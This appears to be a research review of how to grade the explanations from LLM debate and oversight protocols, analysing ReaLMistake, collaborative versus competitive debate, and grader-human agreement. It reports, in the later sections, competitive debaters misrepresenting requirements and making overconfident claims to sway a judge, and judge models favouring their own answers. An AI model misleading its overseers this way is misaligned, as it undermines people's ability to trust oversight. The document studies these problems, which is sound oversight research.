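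The weighted score can also hide uncertainty. A grader that puts all its probability on 3 gives the same score as one that splits it equally between 1 and 5. The split may reflect uncertainty about whether the alleged error is real, which is a good reason for a person to look at it. Keeping the probabilities alongside the average would preserve this information.

The main weakness of rubric scoring is that the grader has to find the error itself. If it overlooks the fraction in Ana's solution, it may give the complaint about the ribbon's purpose a high score because the complaint is clear and factually true. Adding more criteria doesn't necessarily help. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used six, including completeness, conciseness, logical correctness and faithfulness to the source. The ribbon complaint could score well on most of them, and an average would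 then hide its one serious fault. *The Confident Liar* partly addresses this with a separate flag for critical failures, alongside scores for following instructions, justification and use of evidence.

Rubric scores may also be too close together to separate good explanations from bad ones. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, the average scores that models gave each other mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The researchers attribute this to how good the answers were, although some models also favoured their own answers.

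In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 3 models choose the better of two responses unaided, with a rubric or with a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On reasoning tasks, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was right 77.1% of the time unaided, 78.5% with a rubric and 85.7% with a reference. On safety tasks, the rubric helped more than the reference, with accuracy rising from 84.2% unaided to 95.3% with the rubric and 90.0% with the reference. This makes sense because a safety rubric can spell out the policy the judge has to apply, whereas general criteria for good reasoning don't show where a particular argument goes wrong.

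Having a reference made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, worse on chat tasks, where it fell from 64.0% to 57.1%. On reasoning tasks, the largest model scored 96.1% when it reasoned before answering, higher than with any reference or rubric. These models chose between answers rather than grading explanations, but the result suggests that a grader should reason before giving its score. G-Eval's scores-only form doesn't allow this.

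### A three-level label for faithfulness

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used a much coarser rubric. They trained models with few examples, partly false answer labels, or substitute rewards such as agreement among a model's own answers. They had o3 grade whether the models' reasoning supported their final answers.

The grader first identifies the final answer and the main line of reasoning in one to three sentences. It then returns 1 if the reasoning is a coherent derivation of that answer, 0.5 if it moves towards the answer but has major gaps or serious errors, and 0 if it doesn't support the answer. For $N$ problems with $K$ responses each, the estimated rate of label $l$ is

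$$\hat F(l) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{s_{ik}=l\},$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the label for response $k$ to problem $i$, and the bold 1 counts a response only if it has label $l$. With 8 problems and 16 responses to each, every measurement rests on 128 grades.

Rahman and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but their prompt tells the grader that the final answer may be wrong and to judge only whether the reasoning leads to it. Suppose a reviewer misreads the 8 in Ana's problem as 6, calculates that each piece should be 2 metres long, and concludes that 3/2 is an error. The conclusion follows from the misreading, so this explanation would probably get a 1. The label helps find answers that don't follow from the reasoning, as Rahman and colleagues intended, but it can't replace a comparison with the correct reasons.

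To check the grader, they had two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 3 Flash, label the same 16 outputs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.752 between o3 and GPT-OSS-20B and 0.649 between o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Rahman and colleagues call this substantial, and a small manual check also found fair alignment. But with only 16 outputs, all from one maths model, a single changed label moves the observed agreement by more than 6 percentage points.

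### Checking each step

A reviewer could explain the ribbon error in four steps: the user allows only whole numbers; the solution divides 12 by 8; the result is 3/2; and 3/2 isn't a whole number, so the problem breaks the instruction. In step checking, the grader marks each step separately, so a reader can see exactly where an argument fails.

Researchers then have to combine the marks into one score. Suppose the reviewer who misread 8 as 6 reasons in four steps: the user allows only whole numbers, the solution should divide 12 by 6, this gives 2, and the stated 3/2 is therefore wrong. Only the second step fails, since the others are true or follow from it. Averaging the marks gives 75%, while requiring every step to pass gives 0. The stricter rule is better for error detection because one false step can lead a reviewer to report an error that doesn't exist.

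Missing steps are harder to catch than false ones. "The solution gives 3/2 metres, so it breaks the instruction" contains nothing false, but it omits what the instruction was. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the grader found 31% of such omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. Suppose 10 out of 100 explanations have a missing step and the rest are sound. The grader would find 9 of the 10 with the omission prompt and wrongly flag 45 others. With the list of error types, it would find about 8 and wrongly flag 18. The prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts.

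*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar approach to security vulnerabilities. Its system, VERA, audits a model's reasoning in several stages and sorts the failures into categories, partly to find correct verdicts that rest on bad reasoning.

### Rating separate claims

The fourth design splits an explanation into claims and labels each one "supported", "contradicted" or, in some versions, "unclear". Chen and colleagues rate claims from debate transcripts in this way. If $S$, $C$ and $U$ are the numbers of claims with each label, the support rate is

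$$\frac{S}{S + C + U}.$$

Some researchers might prefer to leave out $U$, but then an explanation loses nothing for claims that nobody can check.

The explanation that names the fraction scores well because the text supports all three of its claims: the solution contains 3/2, 3/2 isn't a whole number, and the user allowed only whole numbers. The other explanation's score depends on how the grader splits it into claims. If the only claim is "The problem doesn't say what the ribbon is for", which is true, the support rate is 100%. If the grader also extracts the implied claim that the omission breaks the user's instructions, the rate drops to 50%. The reviewer could then raise it to 75% by adding that the ribbon is 12 metres long and that Ana cuts it into 8 pieces.

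Claim ratings are therefore good for detecting invented evidence but poor for checking whether an explanation identifies the right error, because they measure faithfulness to the source more directly than faithfulness to correct reasoning.

### From grades to a rate

With yes/no grades, the alignment rate is the mean of the grader's decisions. If $g_i$ is 1 when the grader accepts explanation $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the rate for $m$ explanations is

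$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i.$$

This formula leaves open which explanations to include. Suppose there are $n$ answers with errors, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the protocol's verdict on answer $i$ is right. The joint measure is the share of all $n$ cases with both a right verdict and a right reason. The conditional measure is the share of right verdicts that have a right reason:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i g_i, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i}.$$

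The choice between them can reverse a ranking. Imagine that two protocols review the same 100 faulty answers.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 90 | 60 |
| Right verdicts with right reasons | 45 | 40 |
| Joint measure | 45% | 40% |
| Conditional measure | 50% | 67% |

A leads on the joint measure because it catches many more errors, but half of its right verdicts have wrong reasons. A is the better choice for repairing as many of the 100 answers as possible, because its explanations lead to five more correct repairs. B's explanations are more often right when its verdict is right, but this doesn't prove that B reasons better. It may have caught only the obvious errors, which are also the easiest to explain. Comparing the two protocols on the errors that both caught would be fairer.

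Rahman and colleagues report a conditional measure of this kind, the share of correct responses whose reasoning supports the answer. On maths problems, this share was much lower for a Llama model than for Qwen models during training, although the Llama model reached high training rewards sooner. They conclude that the Llama model had memorised many of its correct answers.

Neither measure includes false alarms, since both cover only faulty answers. A user who sees an "error" verdict doesn't know whether it is correct, so they may care more about the share of all "error" verdicts that come with a right reason. If A also flags 30 sound answers and B flags none, that share is 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, for A and stays at 67% for B.

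### What the grader sees and what it counts

A grader that reads only the reasons may accept an explanation whose verdict is wrong. For example, "The solution contains 3/2, but the result is correct, so there is no error" mentions the fraction but dismisses it. Showing the verdict makes this mistake less likely, but a grader shown that the verdict is right may judge the reasons more leniently. A simple precaution is to have a program compare the verdicts and the grader judge only the reasons. This isn't possible for Rahman and colleagues' label, because their grader needs the final answer to decide whether the reasoning supports it.

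When an answer has several errors, someone must decide how to grade an explanation that names only some of them. GPT-4's problem about Marla the runner had three faults, and the later GPT-4 reviewer named only one. That explanation passes if one match is enough, fails if every fault must be named, and gets 1/3 under partial credit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* avoids this choice by designating one planted error in each answer as the core error. Benchmarks of naturally occurring mistakes can't do this so easily, so they need a stated rule for incomplete explanations if the grade is yes/no.

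Partial credit lowers an explanation's score for the errors it misses, but not for the false claims it adds. Suppose a reviewer of Ana's problem names the fraction as the error but also claims that 12 divided by 8 is 2. The reviewer gets full credit for finding the only error, even though one of its two reasons is false. Someone who follows the explanation may fix the fraction and introduce a calculation error. The *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* prompt is ambiguous here, because naming the planted error earns a 1 and naming a different error earns a 0. The clinical grader's prompt handles this case better because it has separate yes/no marks for invented content, omissions and incompleteness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) goes further and penalises invented faults during training. Its verifier lists the problems it finds in a mathematical proof, and a second check, called meta-verification, tests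 whether those problems are real.

The score also depends on which text the grader reads. Grading the whole transcript gives the protocol credit if the right reason appears anywhere in the debate, even if the debate judge ignored it. This favors long transcripts because they contain more attempts. In a competitive debate about a faulty answer, one debater always has to argue that there is an error, so it may name the right one while the judge chooses a different reason or the wrong verdict. Grading only the final explanation measures what a user would receive. *The Confident Liar* instead grades each debater's reasoning, which can show who introduced a mistake but doesn't produce a single score for the protocol.

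### One grader or several

A panel of graders can reduce some of these mistakes. If three graders were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But the same misleading explanation may fool all three. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several answers from their largest model, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose only from 77.1% to 77.8%, while the computation tripled.

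Different models may agree so often that a majority vote changes few decisions. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which studies whether models correct mistakes, compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges. All three agreed on 95.0% of 238 samples, so a majority vote could have changed a single judge's decision in only about 12 cases. The choice of judge therefore matters less for that task, but the agreement rate doesn't show how often all three were wrong together.

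A majority vote can also overrule the one grader that noticed something important. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), judges discuss their decisions, revise them, and stop once their answers are stable. This was more accurate than majority voting in the paper's experiments. Discussion might help if one grader sees that the user never required a purpose for the ribbon and can explain this to the others. But the panel can also talk its best member out of a correct grade, as the consultants in Disagreement Resolution sometimes did with correct answers.

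Biskupski and Kleber tested a method that uses less computation. A second-level judge receives the original task and the first judge's complete output, then corrects any mistakes in the verdict or reasons. They used the same model for both roles, so both judges may overlook the same faults.

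## The experiment that compared competitive and collaborative debate

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of debate on the same answers and graded the explanations as well as the verdicts. They published the first version of the study in October 2025. A later version, under a new title, adds consensus-seeking debate, repeated runs and a breakdown of the mistakes each protocol identified. Both versions use ReaLMistake, the benchmark that contains the problem about Marla the runner.

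### The answers under review

ReaLMistake contains 420 answers by GPT-4 and 480 by Llama 2 70B, split evenly across three tasks. One task is to write a maths word problem that meets two to four requirements, like Ana's ribbon problem. Another is to check every part of a claim against excerpts from web articles. The last is to answer a factual question or say that it is unanswerable. Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a wrong number or noun into some of these questions.

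The researchers chose tasks in which people can agree on what counts as an error. Summarization was unsuitable because readers may disagree about whether a missing point is important. One annotator labelled each answer and a second checked the label. The team then removed 3.8% of the cases because the answer had another kind of fault, such as bad grammar, or because the label was a matter of opinion.

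On this benchmark, recall is the share of faulty answers that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The later version of GPT-4 had 95% precision but only 12% recall when it reviewed fact verifications by its predecessor. Human experts scored about 95% on both. Among the 12 models in the study, stronger ones were generally more precise but missed more errors. Kamoi and colleagues also tried sampling five answers from each model, taking a majority vote among several models, and adding written evaluation steps to the prompt. None of these improved detection, which was a reason to try debate.

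The researchers manually checked the explanations in 300 outputs, all reviews of GPT-4's answers. For each output, they recorded whether the verdict was right and whether the reasoning was correct, insufficient, wrong or absent. "Insufficient" meant that the detector had skipped some requirements or missed some errors. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus still made mistakes, especially on the maths problems. The open-source models also reported errors in correct answers, which lowered their precision. The sample is small enough that a single output changes a model's result on a task by 5 percentage points, but people judged the explanations and distinguished incomplete reasoning from wrong reasoning.

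### Models and scores

The debaters in the October 2025 version were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B, and two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A sixth model, Qwen 2.5 72B, appeared in a smaller comparison. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and they reviewed answers written by models from 2023. The effects may be quite different with the systems available at the end of 2026.

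Chen and colleagues paired different models because they tend to make different mistakes. A judge that always sided with whichever debater was right would give 18% to 77% fewer wrong verdicts than the better debater alone, depending on the pair and the task. The actual judge was far from perfect, and was the same model as the first debater. Debates lasted two rounds. As a simple alternative to debate, an "ensemble" returned the two models' verdict when they agreed and picked one at random when they didn't.

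The main score was F2, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

The better-known F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, weights precision and recall equally. Chen and colleagues preferred F2 because they thought missing an error was worse than raising a false alarm. The table gives F2 scores for GPT-4's answers, averaged over the three tasks, in percent.

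| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better debater alone | Ensemble | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 57.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B | 82.2 | 74.4 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
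| Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Mistral 7B | 71.4 | 69.6 | 46.2 | 74.4 |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 81.3 |

Collaborative debate scored 6 to 57 points higher than competitive debate with every pair. It also beat the better debater alone in seven of the eight rows, though by at most 7 points, while competitive debate never beat the better debater alone. Both kinds of debate scored higher on Llama 2's answers with every pair tested, but the pattern was the same.

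In the revised version, the researchers repeated the comparison with several random seeds and found that collaborative debate's advantage over the other protocols and over single models was statistically significant. Collaborative debate was the only protocol that scored higher than the stronger debater alone, averaged over six pairs. Consensus-seeking debate helped when the two models were about equally good, but otherwise it scored close to their average because the stronger model gave up correct judgements to agree with the weaker one. In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chen and colleagues reported a gain of up to 10 percentage points over earlier debate protocols. In the revised paper's abstract, they give no figure and instead report a consistent advantage across seeds.

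### What made collaborative debate score higher

In the first two rows of the table, the same two models played the same game with their roles swapped. Competitive debate scored 57.3 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 80.2 when Llama 3.1 was. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of competitive debate to its incentives, but incentives don't easily explain this 23-point difference, because the debaters' incentives were the same in both cases. Swapping the roles also changed which model spoke first, but much of the poor performance seems to depend on how a particular judge reads an argument.

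The researchers also removed three parts of the collaborative prompt: the quotation check, the stated confidence, and the requirement that debaters name a possible flaw in their own argument. This made little difference to the verdicts on average, with F2 falling from 86.3 to 85.6. Fact verification got about 5 points worse, while answerability got 3 points better. A person reading a debate might still value checked quotations and admitted weaknesses.

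Chen and colleagues conclude that the collaborative structure itself accounts for most of the improvement, because 85.6 is still far above competitive debate's 57.3. But that comparison mixes results from two judges. The 57.3 comes from the run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, while this test's full-prompt scores match the run with Llama 3.1 as judge. Competitive debate scored 80.2 with Llama 3.1 judging, so the relevant gap is about 5 points, not 28.

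For collaborative debate to help, the debaters also had to be different models. When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself, with a third copy as judge, collaborative debate averaged 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. With the weaker Mistral 7B as judge, the average fell to 74.4. Competitive debate did worse in both tests, at 61.2 and 53.2. In scalable oversight, the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters, and in the test with a weaker judge, accepting GPT-4o-mini's own verdict would have worked better than either kind of debate.

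The number of tokens (word fragments) used explains little of the difference between the protocols. A collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 used about 13,300 tokens, and a competitive one used about 11,400.

### A reviewer that always says "error"

All these F2 scores look less impressive next to a program that returns "error" without reading anything. Of GPT-4's 140 maths problems, 87 are faulty. The program flags all of them, so its recall is 1, and 87 of its 140 flags are right, so its precision is 0.621. Its score is

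$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times 0.621 \times 1}{4 \times 0.621 + 1} \approx 0.891.$$

The other two tasks have almost the same share of errors, and the program averages about 89.2% over all three. The best collaborative average was 86.3%. For Llama 2's answers, of which about 80% are faulty, the program would average 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for the best collaborative pair.

Even human experts barely beat the program on GPT-4's answers, with an average F2 of 89.4%. (The paper's table swaps their F1 and F2 averages.) On the maths problems, the experts' F2 was 84.9%, lower than the program's, although every error they reported was real.

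The baseline in ReaLMistake doesn't reveal this problem. Kamoi and colleagues compared their detectors with guessing "error" at random as often as errors occur, which is about 62% of the time for GPT-4's answers. This gets an F1 of about 62%, whereas always answering "error" gets 77%. Chen and colleagues report neither baseline. Even on F1, their GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 pair scores 76.3%, slightly below always answering "error".

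It is possible to work out how often a protocol raised false alarms, although the results table doesn't list them. Let $E$ be the number of faulty answers, $T$ the number of those that the reviewer flagged, and $N$ the number of all answers it flagged. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{E + N}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{5T}{4E + N}.$$

Since $E$ is known, the two scores determine $T$ and $N$. For example, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 scored 78.38% and 90.06% on the maths problems, where $E = 87$, so $T = 87$ and $N = 135$. The pair flagged every faulty problem, but also 48 of the 53 sound ones.

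The next table gives combined counts, calculated this way, for the maths and answerability tasks. It leaves out fact verification, where the scores are consistent with 85 faulty answers instead of the benchmark's 88, perhaps because a few cases dropped out.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers flagged (of 174) | Sound answers flagged (of 106) | Average F2 on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 174 | 106 | 89.2 |
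| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, collaborative | 165 | 90 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, competitive | 91 | 41 | 57.3 |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 140 | 37 | 81.3 |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 65 | 26 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 121 | 32 | 74.1 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 122 | 33 | 71.4 |

The collaborative pair with the highest F2 flagged 95% of the faulty answers and 85% of the sound ones, so its "error" verdicts carried very little information. In competitive debate, the same two models flagged 52% of the faulty answers and 39% of the sound ones. That is also poor, but the gap between the rates is slightly wider, at 14 points instead of 10. The 29-point difference in F2 between these two debates therefore comes mostly from how often the models gave an "error" verdict, not from how well they told faulty answers from sound ones.

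Collaboration did much better with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Together, they flagged 80% of the faulty answers and 35% of the sound ones. They caught at least 18 more errors than either model alone and raised at most five more false alarms. This is the study's best evidence that collaborative debate improves verdicts, but the two models' F2 score was 5 points lower than that of the pair that flagged almost everything.

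F2 would be a sensible score if missed errors were so harmful that a few extra false alarms hardly mattered. But in that case, the best policy on this benchmark would be to send every answer to a person, without any debate. When a reviewer flags nearly everything, its verdict is of little use, so it can add value only by telling the user what is wrong.

### Grading the explanations

Chen and colleagues checked whether correct verdicts came with correct reasons by having a language model compare the explanations from competitive and collaborative debates with the human-written explanations in ReaLMistake. They did this for two pairs of models, GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.1 with DeepSeek-R1. They calculated an alignment rate for each protocol and report that collaborative debate's explanations agreed better with the human ones.

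The October 2025 version describes this test in a short paragraph that gives only the direction of the result and omits most of the details needed to evaluate it. It doesn't name the grader, quote its prompt, state how many explanations it graded or mention any human check of the grades. It's also unclear whether the grader saw the debate judge's explanation or the whole transcript, and how it treated an explanation that named only one of several faults.

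The most serious omission is the rate's denominator. If the rate covers all faulty answers, it measures correct verdicts and correct reasons jointly, so a protocol that produces more "error" verdicts has more chances to score. On the maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as judge and Llama 3.1 as the other debater, collaborative debate flagged all 87 faulty problems and competitive debate flagged 57, by the counts above. If two thirds of the correct verdicts had correct reasons under both protocols, the joint rate would be 67% for collaborative debate and 44% for competitive debate, even though both explained their correct verdicts equally well. A rate that covered only the faulty answers each protocol flagged would avoid this problem, but it would compare the protocols on different sets of answers.

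The first version presents this test under the heading "Faithfulness of explanations", while the revised version calls the measure "explanation alignment". Many researchers would have taken the old name to mean faithfulness to the model's own process, which the test doesn't measure. The new name avoids that confusion and makes it clearer that the score depends on the quality of the human explanation used as the standard.

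The revised version also counts how often debaters in the transcripts misrepresented the task's requirements, made overconfident claims, or repeated each other almost word for word. Misrepresentation and overconfidence were the main problems in competitive debate, while repetition was the main problem in consensus-seeking debate. Collaborative debate reduced all three. In one illustration, competitive debaters call an answer "fundamentally flawed" to sway the judge.

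These counts support the idea that competitive debaters mislead judges, but they partly measure how well the models followed their prompts. Collaborative debaters are told to be scholarly, avoid repetition and name a weakness in their own argument, so those that comply will sound less overconfident. A debater can follow these instructions and still criticize Ana's problem for not mentioning what the ribbon is for. The researchers' ratings of individual claims have a similar limit, since that criticism is true.

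### Finding the same mistakes as the annotators

The appendix of the revised version contains a more informative test. Chen and colleagues sorted the mistakes that human annotators had found in the maths problems into five categories and counted how many each reviewer identified. The debaters were Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and each was also tested alone.

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in this table are inferred. For the most common category, the percentages are 17.6, 38.2 and 44.1, and the smallest total that produces all three is 34, with 6, 13 and 15 mistakes identified. The smallest totals for the other categories are 12, 10, 7 and 2. Multiples of these totals would also fit. The last row is also inferred, from the pair's F1 and F2 scores in the October 2025 version.

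| | Total | Llama 3.1 alone | DeepSeek-R1 alone | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of number | 34 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Required phrase | 12 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable problem | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Missing required content | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Calculation error | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All mistakes identified** | **65** | **16** | **26** | **23** | **29** |
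| Faulty problems flagged | 87 | 86 | 74 | 37 | 84 |

Chen and colleagues write that collaborative debate identified the annotators' mistakes at "consistently higher rates" than competitive debate and both single models. Collaborative debate had the highest total, but it tied with DeepSeek-R1 in three of the five categories and found only three more mistakes across the other two. Even if it found everything that DeepSeek-R1 found and three mistakes more, that would be weak evidence that it is the better reviewer. If two equally good reviewers disagreed on three mistakes, one of them would find all three a quarter of the time.

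The comparison may also favour the debates, because the researchers searched whole debate transcripts for the annotators' mistakes, and the transcripts are longer than one model's explanation. DeepSeek-R1 was itself one of the debaters, so the debates' lead of three mistakes could come from the extra text alone.

The most striking contrast is between the last two rows. Llama 3.1 working alone flagged 86 of the 87 faulty problems but identified only 16 of the 65 annotated mistakes, so someone who used its explanations to repair the problems would often have changed the wrong thing. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 12 fewer faulty problems and identified 10 more mistakes. Collaborative debate flagged nearly as many faulty problems as Llama 3.1 and identified more mistakes than either model, but still fewer than half of them. In the category that includes the fraction in Ana's solution, it identified 15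 of 34.

A problem can have several faults, as Marla's did, so a reviewer that names one and overlooks another has still given a correct reason for its verdict. But collaborative debate missed only three faulty problems and left 36 mistakes unidentified. If the same runs produced both results, most of those 36 mistakes must be in problems it correctly flagged.

The two kinds of debate also differ much less in their reasons than in their verdicts. Collaborative debate flagged more than twice as many faulty problems as competitive debate, 84 against 37, but identified only about a quarter more mistakes, 29 against 23. Perhaps competitive debaters often named the right mistake and the judge then decided that there was no error. That would fit the design, in which one of the two debaters always has to argue that the answer is faulty. Alternatively, if the researchers counted a mistake only when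 the verdict was right too, then competitive debate gave good reasons for a large share of the few errors it caught. The remedy would be a better judge in the first case and more willingness to report errors in the second. Telling the two cases apart would require grading the debaters' arguments and the judge's explanation separately.

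## How graders compare with human readers and with planted errors

The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper reports no human check of its grader, so accepting its alignment rates means trusting the grader. Researchers can check a grader in two main ways. They can compare its grades with people's grades of the same explanations, or they can plant an error in sound reasoning and see whether the grader finds it. People can grade explanations as models actually write them, but they disagree with each other. Researchers know where a planted error is, but it may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

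### High grades for unfaithful explanations

An early warning came from *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which used debate to improve explanations of verdicts that were already known. GPT-3.5 Turbo received a political claim, several pieces of evidence and the correct label, and wrote an explanation of the label. Two debaters then listed the explanation's faults, read each other's lists and revised their own. A judge model ended the debate when the lists agreed, and a "refiner" rewrote the explanation to fix the listed faults. This method, called Multi-Agent Debate Refinement (MADR), seeks consensus between the debaters and aims to make the explanation faithful to the source.

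One of their examples shows how such a consensus can go wrong. The claim was that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of political jokes. The first explanation correctly described the claim as suggesting that he wrote the list. One debater objected that the claim doesn't suggest this but "falsely attributes" the list to him. The other debater adopted the objection, the judge found that they agreed, and the refiner changed a sentence that was already accurate.

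GPT-4 Turbo graded the explanations from 1 to 5 with the G-Eval method. Four versions of the prompt had it grade either the whole explanation or one sentence at a time, with or without a list of nine error types. Crowd workers who had passed two qualifying tests then looked for the same nine error types in 20 explanations per method. Besides MADR, the methods were a plain prompt, chain-of-thought (the model reasons in writing before it explains) and self-refinement (one model criticises and revises its own explanation).

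| Method | Grader's average scores, lowest to highest prompt | Explanations people found faithful, of 20 | Errors people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.70 to 4.92 | 4 | 25 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.76 to 4.96 | 1 | 42 |
| Self-refinement | 4.70 to 4.89 | 4 | 32 |
| MADR | 4.82 to 4.99 | 6 | 17 |

The grader gave every method nearly full marks, while people found only 5% to 30% of the explanations faithful. Part of this gap probably comes from people using a stricter scale. Their list of error types includes irrelevant evidence, so a single unnecessary detail could make an explanation unfaithful even if it deserved a 4 out of 5 from the grader. MADR's 14 unfaithful explanations had only 17 errors in total. But the stricter scale can't explain chain-of-thought's ranking. It came second with three of the four grader prompts but clearly last with people, who marked about two errors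 per explanation.

The human result for MADR is also weaker than it looks, because the difference between 30% and 20% is two explanations. The fall from 25 errors to 17 is somewhat better evidence, but the workers were looking for error types from the same list that MADR's debaters had used.

To measure agreement on individual explanations, Kim and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of explanations. A pair is concordant if the grader and the people put the two in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The researchers used a version called tau-c, which allows for ties:

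$$\tau_c = \frac{2m\,(C - D)}{n^2\,(m-1)},$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $n$ is the number of explanations and $m$ is the number of levels on the shorter of the two scales. Without ties, tau is simply the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. If people rank three explanations A, B, C and the grader ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is 1/3.

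When GPT-4 Turbo graded whole explanations without the list of error types, its tau was 0.008, no better than random scoring. Adding the list raised it to 0.128. Grading sentence by sentence gave 0.105 without the list and 0.150 with it. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.150 means the grader puts 57.5% of pairs in the same order as the human readers, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers recommend sentence-level grading with the list, which seems sensible, but their data are hardly enough to show which of the better prompts is best. If the figures cover all 80 explanations, a random grader's tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

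The comparison also depends on which people serve as the standard. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers and two model judges with experts who rated the same summaries. It measures agreement with an alpha statistic, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When rating how consistent summaries were with their source, the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts, while the model Gemma 3 reached 0.65. A grader that disagrees with untrained readers may therefore be right. Unreliable human ratings are less of a worry in the fact-checking study, whose workers agreed fairly well with one of the researchers, although its qualifying tests also selected workers who saw errors the way the researchers did.

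The fact-checking study used models from 2023, so its figures are weak evidence of how well a current grader would do. They do show that a grader can rate a method as excellent when careful readers find it poor.

### Grading what debaters write

*The Confident Liar* is more directly about debate, because its grader scores the debaters' own arguments. GPT-4o-mini played both an advocate, which argued that a school essay deserved a particular score, and a critic, which challenged the advocate's reading. GPT-5-mini graded each argument from 1 to 3 on three criteria and set the total to 0 if it found a critical failure such as invented evidence.

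The researchers compared these grades with the confidence of the model that wrote the arguments, measured by the probability it had assigned to each token. Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rank orders to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.34 for the advocate and 0.18 for the critic. The researchers used AUROC for critical failures. This is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen failed argument as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Token confidence reached 0.80 for the advocate and 0.63 for the critic, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

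None of this shows that the grades were right, because no person graded the arguments and a model can assign high confidence to a bad one. Conventional, fluent prose tends to get high token probabilities and may also get high grades, so confidence and grades could agree even if neither reflects the quality of the reasoning. The correlations are also the best that the researchers found after trying many measures of confidence, which makes them look stronger than they are. The experiments cover only essay scoring. The researchers still planned to run tests on maths and factual questions and to compare several graders.

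Confidence that a model states in words seems to be an even poorer guide. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open models solve maths problems and state their confidence after every step. At the step where they made their first mistake, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. ColMAD's debaters also state a confidence score, but such scores would be of little use to a debate judge.

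### Expert graders and German law exams

The best recent comparison of a model grader with experts comes from law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected written solutions to German legal cases, which must show how each legal condition applies to the facts. GPT-5.4-mini scored the solutions out of 100 on ten criteria, comparing each with a reference solution. For each of 15 cases, the researchers picked one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three experts graded each of these 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it.

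| | Written by people, half of them with AI | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 30 | 15 |
| Pearson's r | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average distance from the experts' mean, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Experts the grader could replace | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

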